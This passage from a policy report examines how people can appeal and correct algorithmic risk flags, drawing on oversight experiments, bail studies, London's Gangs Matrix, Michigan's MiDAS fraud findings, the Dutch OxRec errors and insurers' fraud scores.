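| A tribunal or court | Highest | Months or years | Highest, especially in court | Can order disclosure, but may respect trade secrecy |

The unit that issued the flag can correct a mistaken identity in an afternoon, and many clerical errors need no further review. But that unit is a poor judge of an appeal that implies its own work was bad. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), an ethnography of American pretrial officers, describes how personal, professional and organisational pressures lead them to override risk tools. Fear of blame is likely to put pressure on a reviewer, because an officer who removes a flag may have to answer for it if the person later shoots somebody.

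There is good evidence that blame affects decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail in Kentucky, where judges already knew whether a tool rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The tool's predictions stayed the same, yet the recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that this happened because a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever wrote it. An agency can protect its reviewers from blame in a similar way by stating in writing when they must remove a flag.

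A separate internal unit should report to a different manager and have no target for the number of flags. It can get access to the model quickly, but it shares the agency's budget and reputation. A regulator is better placed to find a fault that affects thousands of people, though it may not decide whether a particular person belongs on a list. Many ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy, but some insurance ombudsmen can make decisions that bind the company.

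A tribunal or court can usually make a binding decision, but *Loomis* shows that judges may decline to examine how the tool works. Judges also face public pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that American judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rates at which defendants offended or missed court changed little. A reviewer's job security therefore matters more than whether the reviewer is called a judge.

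A separate unit within the agency should do the first review of most flags, and the person flagged should be able to appeal to a tribunal. If the flag keeps someone in custody or off flights, the first reviewer should be independent of the agency. Either reviewer should be able to refer a suspected software fault to a regulator.

### Experiments on human oversight

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran one of the early experiments on this question in 2019. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, summarises the results. Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted reoffending more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The recommendations also affected high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

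The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed timed arithmetic tasks and played a game that tested whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

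One group of professionals decided alone. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw those of a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow its recommendations as the second group was to follow the fair AI's.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic one led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. This happened even though the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Frequent disagreement with the software therefore does not prove that an agency's staff are correcting its bias.

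In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment concerned hiring and lending, and applicants could not respond to the recommendations, so it is better evidence about routine oversight than about appeals.

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a vendor's summary, reports that the 528 participants copied the recommendations' racial bias almost perfectly.

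Human oversight sometimes helps. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, human checking raised the gender fairness of AI recommendations from at most 0.699 to 0.791 on a scale where higher is fairer. Recruiters searching by hand scored 0.813, and those who checked the recommendations and then searched for more candidates did best. They could add people the software had missed, which a reviewer who can only approve or reject a flag cannot do.

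The evidence for another possible remedy, warning reviewers about bias, is weak. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or refuse parole under three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations that were right half the time, and with similar recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for male and for female candidates was 24 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart added. For Black and white candidates, the gaps were 27, 17 and 11 points.

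The improvement may come from the study's design rather than the chart. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and chance produces bigger gaps in smaller samples. An unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, and the reported gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but the figures give little reason to think that the chart reduced bias.

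### Judges who depart from risk tools

Judges follow risk tools less closely than these experiments might suggest. In Virginia, a sentencing tool recommended alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people who scored just below the cut-off, and so qualified for the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of all the people who qualified.

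The tool had no clear effect on reoffending. One reason is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom it rated as high risk. This need not be a mistake, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities grew, partly because judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score. In a 2024 version of the Kentucky study, Albright likewise found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

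Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether judges improve on a tool when they override it. They studied bail in a large American city where defendants were assigned to judges almost at random. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They compared each judge with the tool at the same overall release rate.

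About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10 per cent beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

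*Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. The review finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, although nearly all the good studies are American and cover only a few tools.

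An appeal procedure should direct the reviewer to facts that the software lacked or got wrong. It cannot depend on the reviewer's instinct for who is dangerous, because most judges who relied on their own instinct did worse than the tool.

### Whether review legitimises bad tools

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green argued that the policies can do harm, because they give officials a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty tools. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

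Defenders of appeals can reply that checking every recommendation in a queue differs from deciding a contested case. An appellant such as Marsh brings a custody record that no routine overseer would have looked for, and an independent reviewer has less reason to defend the original decision. The results for the best bail judges also suggest that people with relevant outside information can do better than a tool. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's account of its experiment, concludes that oversight needs continuous monitoring and clear rules for overriding.

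This reply is plausible, but none of these experiments tested an independent appeal panel. Even if it is correct, much of Green's argument still holds. A good appeal procedure does not justify continuing to use a tool if 85 per cent of its flags are false, as in Michigan.

### Who has to prove what

An appeal procedure should never require a person to prove that they will not offend. Suppose a man's evidence lowers his estimated risk from 30 to 5 per cent. Of 100 people like him, 95 will not offend, but none of them can prove it beforehand.

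Acting on the flag can also keep the flagged person from producing evidence against it, since someone in detention can never show how he would have behaved outside. Camner McKay (2025) similarly points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision. An authority that puts the burden of proof on the flagged person may therefore detain many harmless people without ever seeing a case that proves it wrong.

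The authority should instead have to justify the flag on current, verifiable facts. It would have to show that:

1. The recorded facts are true and concern this person.
2. They are recent enough to matter, and later events have not overtaken them.
3. The software applied the right formula, and a suitable study supports the score for people like the appellant.
4. The risk is high enough to justify what officials are doing because of the flag.

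The appellant has to identify what seems wrong or missing, and the authority must then answer. It is fair to ask for evidence that only the appellant holds. Marsh, for example, could produce a new tenancy agreement to show that he no longer lives with the housemate he fought.

Neither side can prove what the person will do, and this rule doesn't require the authority to. It only needs to establish the facts and a reliable estimate of the risk. In Robert McDaniel's case, Chicago police could have shown that his friend had been shot and that the two had once been arrested together. They would also have needed a sound study linking such facts to future shootings, and a reason why the risk justified a warning at his home.

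When a flag concerns past conduct, the authority should prove that the conduct occurred. A high fraud score may justify asking for payslips, but it does not show that a claimant hid wages. If only 15 per cent of a system's flags are right, a flag alone does not make fraud more likely than not.

### How strong the proof must be

For most flags, the authority should have to show that each disputed fact is more likely true than not. This standard of proof is separate from the risk threshold. A reviewer may be 90 per cent sure that a man was arrested and still put his risk of offending at 20 per cent.

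The standard of proof can decide the case. Suppose a flag applies at a risk of 25 per cent, and the appellant's risk is 30 per cent if an arrest is counted and 15 per cent if it is not. The reviewer is 60 per cent sure that the arrest was his. Under the ordinary standard, the reviewer counts the arrest in full and keeps the flag. Weighting the two risks by the reviewer's confidence would give 24 per cent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15), just below the threshold. If the flag leads to detention or a travel ban, the authority should have to show that a disputed fact is highly probable, and the reviewer in this example would then leave the arrest out.

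The reviewer should also decide the case from scratch. If the reviewer asks only whether the first officer acted reasonably, an honest mistake, such as attributing someone else's arrest to the flagged person, may go uncorrected.

### When the reviewer sees the score

The Dutch probation service shows its officers the OxRec score immediately before asking for their final judgement. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid warned that this could cause anchoring, in which a person's estimate stays close to the first number they see. Officers' judgements matched the tool in 78 per cent of cases in 2023 and 2024, but nobody can tell how many would have matched without it.

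A reviewer should therefore read the file and settle the disputed facts before seeing the score. The reviewer records those findings, an analyst recalculates the score from them, and the reviewer then decides whether anything outside the model justifies a different result. This order keeps the score from influencing the findings. It also avoids asking the reviewer for an unaided prediction, which the bail research suggests would often be worse than the tool's.

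An appellant may need to discuss the score at the hearing, for instance to argue that the model used an unlawful variable. In that case, the agency can have one person establish the facts and another hear the arguments about the model.

### Suspension and deadlines

The flag should have no adverse consequences until someone has properly reviewed it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority's advice to the government, takes a similar approach. Under that advice, an agency needs no specific law to use software that picks cases for human assessment, provided it has already investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination. Tweede Kamer (2025), a government answer to parliament, explains that the selection may lead only to steps such as asking questions or gathering information. For example, a benefit agency could ask a flagged claimant for payslips but could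 not yet stop their payments.

The same rule should normally continue to apply during an appeal. Police would stop home visits based on the flag but keep the file, so that neither side loses evidence. They could still respond to new reports of crime. If there is specific evidence of immediate danger, the authority might keep a restriction in place, but an independent reviewer should review that restriction within a few days.

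Some appellants have a reason to delay if the flag is suspended during the appeal, and agencies have one if it stays active. A six-month appeal against a two-year flag takes up a quarter of the flag's term, so even a successful appellant may gain little. A workable timetable might allow the agency 7 days to send the file and the reviewer 28 days to decide, with extensions only for stated reasons. If the agency misses its deadline, the flag should lapse.

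### Reasons and legal help

Dutch probation officers may depart from OxRec but must give reasons when they do. Some told the inspectors that the tool meant they had to think and explain less. A reviewer should have to give written reasons for keeping a flag as well as for removing it, because otherwise keeping it becomes the easier choice. The reasons should list the facts found, the corrected score, any evidence the model did not use, and why the consequence of the flag is or is not justified.

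Reviewers also need to give written reasons because their decisions are hard to judge by results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes that judging whether a decision was biased requires knowing the true outcome, which nobody knows yet when a flag predicts future offending. Written reasons still let a tribunal check whether the reviewer dealt with the appellant's evidence.

Nobody should need a lawyer to begin an appeal. A telephone call or a one-page form is enough to dispute an arrest, and an adviser outside the agency could help with the rest of the appeal. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted support from both the agency and others in the same position. If the flag threatens someone's liberty, the state should pay for a lawyer and, if the model is in dispute, an analyst.

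### The Dutch guidance as a checklist

In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The probation inspectors drew on this guidance and on the authority's 2024 advice. The table turns their main points into questions and gives the inspectors' findings on OxRec.

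| Question for the agency | Finding at the Dutch probation service |
|---|---|
| Does the reviewer consider facts beyond the algorithm's inputs? | Yes. Officers first gather information on matters such as work, housing and attitude. |
| Can the reviewer depart from the result? | Yes, with reasons, but the software puts the score in the report automatically. |
| Does the reviewer know how the tool works and when it is unreliable? | No. The training did not explain enough. |
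| Does the agency guard against too much trust in the tool? | No. A training podcast compared officers' own judgement to tossing a coin. |
| Does the reviewer form a view before seeing the score? | Officers collect the information first, but record their final judgement straight after seeing the score. |

An agency can answer yes to the second question and still have reviewers who rarely depart from the tool's classification. It should support each answer with evidence, such as training records or a sample of decisions, rather than rely on the wording of its policy.

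### Whether the chance to appeal makes a decision seem fairer

People may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair. In a 2023 experiment with 267 participants, Yurrita and colleagues described loan decisions that varied in whether the applicant received an explanation, a human oversaw the algorithm, and the applicant could contest the result. Participants judged the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the result. Human oversight had no detectable effect, which suggests that an agency gains little trust merely by announcing that a person is involved.

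In their later paper, Yurrita and colleagues cite less encouraging results. Some research found that giving people a way to contest decisions did not make the decisions seem more legitimate, and other research found that it did not increase people's sense that they could state their views or influence the result.

Participants in such experiments usually judge an imagined decision, so their answers may not predict how a person feels after a real police visit. A high fairness rating also doesn't mean that reviewers correct mistakes. People might rate a polite hearing highly if they don't know that its reviewers never remove a flag, so an agency should tell appellants how often its reviewers change the result.

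## Correcting the record and undoing what followed from it

A reviewer who decides that a flag was wrong changes one entry in one file. By then the police may have sent that entry to a school or a landlord, or a benefit agency may have taken money because of it. After a successful appeal, the agency that issued the flag should therefore:

1. Change or delete the flag, and correct the record that caused it.
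2. Tell everyone who received the flag, so that they can correct their copies.
3. Stop the old data from producing the same flag again.
4. Reopen decisions that relied on the flag.
5. Compensate the person for losses that nobody can reverse.
6. Look for other people affected by the same fault.

Before starting, the agency should save a restricted copy of the file, because the person may need it to prove what happened.

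### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix after the London riots of 2011 to identify the most harmful gang members in each borough. Officers added people whom intelligence linked to a gang. Each person also had a harm score, based mainly on police records of violence, that put them in a red, amber or green band. Inclusion on the list did not depend on the score, and a substantial number of people stayed on it with a score of zero.

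MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022), from the Mayor of London's policing office, shows how the list changed.

| October | People | Black African-Caribbean | Under 18 | Green band | In custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,331 | 78% | 19% | 54% | 29% |
| 2017 | 3,783 | 78% | 14% | 64% | 32% |
| 2021 | 2,012 | 80% | 8% | 65% | 37% |

The list shrank by almost half between 2017 and 2021, but about two-thirds of the people on it were still in the lowest band and four-fifths were still Black. The analysts found that offending history was the strongest predictor of being on the list. Ethnicity had a smaller effect that they could not rule out. The ethnic makeup of new entries changed faster than that of the whole list, with the Black share of new entries falling from 83 per cent in 2019 to 73 per cent in 2021.

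### Taking a name off and keeping it off

In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ordered the police to change how they ran the Matrix. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* lists the regulator's findings. The Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and for several years nobody at headquarters had properly audited it. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix, so officers went on monitoring people even when intelligence showed they were no longer active in a gang.

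The ICO ordered the police to delete the informal lists. By summer 2019 the police had reviewed everyone in the green band and removed 488 people whom no current information linked to a gang. According to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*, between autumn 2019 and February 2020 they removed another 374 people and added 181. The ICO then accepted that the police had complied with its order.

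A deleted flag can also return if the agency corrects only its own copy of the data. Suppose the probation service removes the false assault arrest from Owen Marsh's file, but the police database still attributes it to him. The next time the service imports police records, the arrest and its five points will come back. The service has to get the police to correct the original entry, and should keep a note that stops its software from matching that arrest to Marsh again.

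Replacing the whole system may not solve the problem either. The police replaced the Matrix with the Violence Harms Assessment in February 2024. In Liberty's *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024), the people who had challenged the Matrix in court predicted that the new system would repeat the discrimination. An auditor could test part of that prediction by checking how many names on the new list came from the old one, and whether officers had found fresh evidence for each.

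### Telling everyone who received the flag

The Metropolitan Police could share its Gangs Matrix with councils, housing associations and education authorities. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix* (2018) warns that merely being on it could lead one of these bodies to deny someone a service. Deleting a name from the police's records does not remove it from copies that other bodies hold.

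In January 2017 an employee of Newham Council in east London emailed 44 recipients a version of the list that named more than 200 people. The BBC's *Newham Council fined £145,000 over gangs list leak* reports that rival gang members obtained photographs of it through Snapchat later that year. No correction notice could have reached everyone who saw those photographs. Some people on the list became victims of violence, though investigators could not say whether the leak was the cause.

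After the ICO's order, the police stopped sending out lists and moved the Matrix to a single secure system. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) explains that outside bodies could view the list but not download it, and only after signing an agreement, which 12 of the 32 boroughs had done by then. The system recorded who viewed, downloaded or edited the data. This makes correction much easier, because outside users see the current list and the log shows who saw the old one, although users could still keep a copy by photographing the screen.

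European law already requires much of this. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or deletes personal data must tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, an insurer that corrects or deletes a fraud marker must notify any shared industry database it sent the marker to. If the person concerned asks, the organisation must also tell them who the recipients are. Article 16 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police to notify recipients, who must then correct or delete their own copies.

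An American judge ordered a particularly thorough correction in 2014. Ten years earlier, an FBI agent had filled in a form the wrong way round and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. The entry then spread to other government databases. The judge told the government to trace every record containing the mistake and either remove the mistake or add a correction beside it.

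The people removed from the Gangs Matrix got less. Liberty had sued on behalf of the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK, and the case settled in November 2022, shortly before the hearing. Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) reports that the police conceded the Matrix had operated unlawfully and breached the right to private life. The ICO had accepted the police's changes less than three years earlier, but it had checked compliance with its own order, not with human rights law as a whole.

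The police removed more than 1,100 people in the green band, or 65 per cent of the list, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022). Nobody had to prove that their entry was wrong, so the removals also helped people who would never have appealed. But the police agreed to tell people what data they had held on them, and who had received it, only if they asked. Liberty warned that hundreds might never know they had been on the list. Under the Pasco settlement, too, people might never learn that they had been listed.

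### Reopening the decisions: Michigan

Michigan's MiDAS software flagged unemployment claims, sent the claimants a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud, and began collecting the money, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It made the decision with logic trees, which are fixed series of rules. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software found fraud if a claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

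The software also mishandled wages. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and honestly claimed benefits for the other nine. Spread over the quarter, her wages come to $400 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout her claim.

The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, the highest in the country according to the AI Incident Database, so a claimant accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

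Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, gives an error rate of 93 per cent, which comes from an early review of about 22,000 cases. The 85 per cent given earlier covers all 40,195 fully automated findings. The system accused roughly 40,000 people in total, though Carr and many news reports say it wrongly accused that many. At 85 per cent, about 34,000 of the findings were wrong.

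Few of these people could rely on an ordinary appeal. Claimants had 30 days to protest, and the agency sent many notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. Teddy Broe did not protest a July 2014 finding and came to owe more than $8,000. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 that he had not received its earlier messages.

Protesting on time did not necessarily protect people either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 without having decided the protest. It did not read what he had sent until September, when it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

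The agency eventually reviewed the fraud findings whether or not anyone had appealed, and refunded about $21 million. An agency that discovers a widespread fault should do the same and ignore missed appeal deadlines, especially if the fault caused people to miss them.

Much of the damage remained after the refunds, which many people had spent on the lawyers who won them. People had lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt, and Carr reports that some were still failing credit checks in 2024. To get lenders and courts to reopen their decisions, the agency would have had to write to them as well as repay the claimants.

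### Compensation

Bauserman, Broe and a third claimant, Karl Williams, sued the agency in 2015 for taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. They had six months to sue, and the dispute over when that period began lasted until 2019. A lower court had ruled that it began when the agency issued its notices, so Bauserman's time would have expired on 3 June 2015, 13 days before the agency took his refund. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began when the agency first took the property, which meant that Bauserman and Broe had sued in time but Williams had not.

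In 2022 the same court ruled four to three that people can claim damages from the state for breaches of the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third would have applied an older test and refused damages in this case. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

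About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). That averages $6,250 each before legal fees, and their lawyer said everyone would recover more than they had lost. But 3,200 is only about a tenth of the number of wrong findings. The 2019 ruling on time limits had reduced the number of people who qualified, as the State of Michigan acknowledged in *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

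A parallel federal case, *Cahoo*, went worse for claimants. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let them sue as a class, so a ruling for the named claimants would not have covered everyone else. Ferguson (2023) reports in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders need not face a jury. Claimants seeking money are therefore usually better off suing the agency, where the law allows it, than its leaders.

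American federal courts also consider whether the flag was sent to anyone else. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned an alert that the credit-reporting company TransUnion sold to businesses. The alert checked only people's first and last names against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after his credit report showed a match.

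Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the other 6,332 could not recover damages for the company's careless matching, because a false alert that nobody outside the company had seen had done them no concrete harm. The majority compared such an alert to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the danger was real because TransUnion had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the group in only seven months.

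The majority's reasoning in TransUnion v. Ramirez is weaker for a police list than for a credit file, because the police can act on a flag without sending it to anyone. Even so, an American suing over a flag should ask early for the log of recipients. Without it, someone whose flag was shared may be unable to prove it, and their claim may fail like those of the 6,332 class members who could not recover damages because their files were not shown to have been sent to third parties.

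Other countries differ over which losses a person can recover. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* compares legal experts' answers about an imaginary football fan. Police software flags him as a hooligan because of his tattoos, and the authorities then ban him from matches. In Germany he could recover only the price of his unused tickets. In Italy and the United States he could also claim for non-financial harm, such as distress. In Austria the fan would struggle to prove that the software's warning had caused his loss if an official had imposed the ban.

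### Finding other people with the same fault

TransUnion had already lost a case about the same product before Ramirez visited the dealer. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Sandra Cortez, whom the company had matched with a Colombian woman 27 years younger. Comparing dates of birth would have exposed the mistake, and the company could have run that comparison on every file with an alert, but in 2011 it was still comparing only names.

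An agency that corrects a flag should therefore record the cause in searchable terms. An entry such as "alert based on a name alone, with a different date of birth" lets the agency find everyone else with the same problem, which "wrong decision in the Cortez case" does not. In Michigan, the equivalent searches would have been for fraud findings based on an unanswered questionnaire or on wages spread over a quarter.

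The search should cover the agency's procedures as well as its software. Michigan had taken Bauserman's refund before deciding his protest, and it later faced a separate lawsuit over a similar practice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) explains that the agency had ordered workers to repay benefits before it could determine whether they had protested or appealed in time. Ferguson's *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (2025) reports that a judge approved a $55 million settlement in May 2025, almost three times the Bauserman settlement.

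### When nobody can tell what the flag changed

In February 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament that it could not establish whether OxRec's programming errors had changed anyone's advice or sentence.

The probation service must have stored both the tool's result and the officer's judgement, since the inspectors could compare them. It had no record of what the officer thought before seeing the score.

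The government could still learn more than its answer suggests. If the service has kept people's answers to the tool's questions, it can recalculate every category and tell those whose category was wrong. It could also estimate the overall effect by comparing people assessed before and after it repaired the swapped formulas in autumn 2025. For example, take people whom the correct formula rates as medium and the faulty one as high. If officers rated 60 per cent of them as high before the repair and 45 per cent afterwards, the fault probably changed about 15 judgements in every 100, provided nothing else had changed. This would show roughly how many judgements the fault changed but not which ones, so the service would have to offer a new assessment to everyone in this group who was assessed before the repair.

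The service was also slow to limit the harm. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026) records that the inspectors reported their provisional findings in mid-2025, but that the service did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026. The government said staff needed time to prepare new working methods. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months, including some uses after the repair.

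### The records an agency must keep

Each remedy depends on information that the agency has to save when it makes the decision.

| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Model version, with its formula or code | Running the case again, and finding everyone whom that version scored |
| Inputs, with dates and sources | Finding a wrong fact and correcting it at its source |
| Score | Checking that the rerun reproduces the original result |
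| Threshold | Seeing whether the corrected score still leads to a flag |
| Officer's view before and after seeing the score | Judging whether the score changed the decision |
| Recipients, with dates and what each received | Sending corrections, and proving that the flag reached someone |

The records agencies are most likely to lack are those of the officer's two views. Suppose a tool rated three people as high risk when the correct rating was medium.

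| Officer's view before | Officer's view after | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | High | Reopen the decision first, because the wrong score probably changed it |
| High | High | Reopen it next, because a correct score might have made the officer reconsider |
| Medium | Medium | Correct the record, and reopen the decision only if someone else relied on the score |

If officers record their own view of a case before seeing the software's result, an agency that later finds 200 wrong categories can start with the people most likely to have been harmed by them. Otherwise, it has to reopen all 200 cases or leave the harm in place. Recording a first view takes perhaps a minute, but officers may learn to write something vague that fits any score. The form should therefore require them to choose a category, and the software should lock that choice before displaying the result.

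The law requires only some of these records. Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive makes police log who consults or discloses data in their automated systems and, as far as possible, who receives it. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, once its duties for those systems apply. Six months is far too short for a flag that lasts two years, or for a fault like OxRec's, which went unrepaired for seven.

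Keeping records for longer creates a risk, because somebody could misuse or leak an archive of old flags. The London police limited access to old versions of the Matrix to a few intelligence staff and deleted them after four years. This is a sensible model, but four years may be too short. Someone removed from the Matrix in early 2018 who asked for their record after learning of the 2022 settlement might have found that it no longer existed. An agency should keep the archive until the flag and every decision based on it have ended and the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

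If the agency cannot produce a record it should have kept, the reviewer should assume the error affected the decision and reopen it. Otherwise, agencies that keep poor records would have to correct fewer of their mistakes.

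## Handling challenges to an insurer's fraud flag

An insurer that suspects fraud investigates and decides the case itself, even though its own money is at stake. It can refuse a claim, cancel the policy and enter the customer in a database that other insurers check, without first going to court. The customer still has some advantages over a person on a police list. The customer is likely to notice a refused claim, the accusation concerns a past event that may have left evidence, and Dutch and British customers can take the insurer to an independent complaints body.

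### How an insurer flags a claim

Jacqueline Huskey's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed against the American insurer State Farm, describes a fraud score sold by the software company FRISS. Her lawyers took the description largely from the company's marketing. The software combines the insurer's own claims and policy records with outside data, and has four components:

- Rules set by the insurer.
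- A model made up of thousands of decision trees, each a branching series of tests.
- A text search for suspicious words and phrases.
- A network analysis that looks for links between claims, people and businesses.

The outside data can include local crime statistics, how urban the neighbourhood is, and material from social media. If a claim scores 50 or less, the insurer can pay it quickly. A score slightly above 50 suggests that a claims handler should look more closely, and claims with high scores go to specialists. The software recalculates the score at each stage, including just before payment, so a claim initially set for quick payment can still be stopped.

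Databases shared between insurers expose real fraud. *Meer fraudeurs gepakt, hoogste besparing in vijf jaar* (2025), a factsheet from the Dutch insurers' association Verbond van Verzekeraars, describes a customer who claimed to have lost a friend's Cartier sunglasses in the sea. A shared database contained a claim for the same sunglasses at another insurer. The match alone did not prove fraud, since two people might have insured the same item, but an investigation and an interview established that both claims were invented.

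The consequences of a fraud flag can go well beyond the claim. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025 0828* (2025), from the Dutch complaints body for financial services, describes a travel insurer that concluded a customer had misled it. The insurer refused her claim, cancelled her policy, charged her €395.73 for its fraud coordinator's time and put her in three registers, for one, five and eight years.

### Why a fraud flag is closer to an accusation than a price

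Insurers also score customers to set premiums. A higher premium reflects what people with similar characteristics tend to cost and does not imply wrongdoing by the customer, whereas a fraud flag implies that a particular person may have lied about a particular event. In *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan et al*, a federal court drew a similar distinction in March 2024 between classifying risks, which insurers need to do to set premiums, and processing and paying claims, which involves no actuarial judgement.

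A high local burglary rate is a good reason to charge more for contents insurance but a poor reason to doubt a burglary claim, because honest claims should also be more common in that area. Fraud might be more common there too, but the insurer would need data to show it, and even then the data would not show that a particular customer had lied. To refuse a claim for fraud, the insurer needs evidence about the claim itself.

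### The Netherlands: the external register

Dutch insurers use internal registers to warn staff within the same company or group. More than 160 financial institutions can also warn each other through an external register, the Extern Verwijzingsregister, so an entry there can make it hard to buy insurance anywhere. In 2024, insurers established 9,070 cases of fraud and made 3,567 external entries, according to the Verbond van Verzekeraars.

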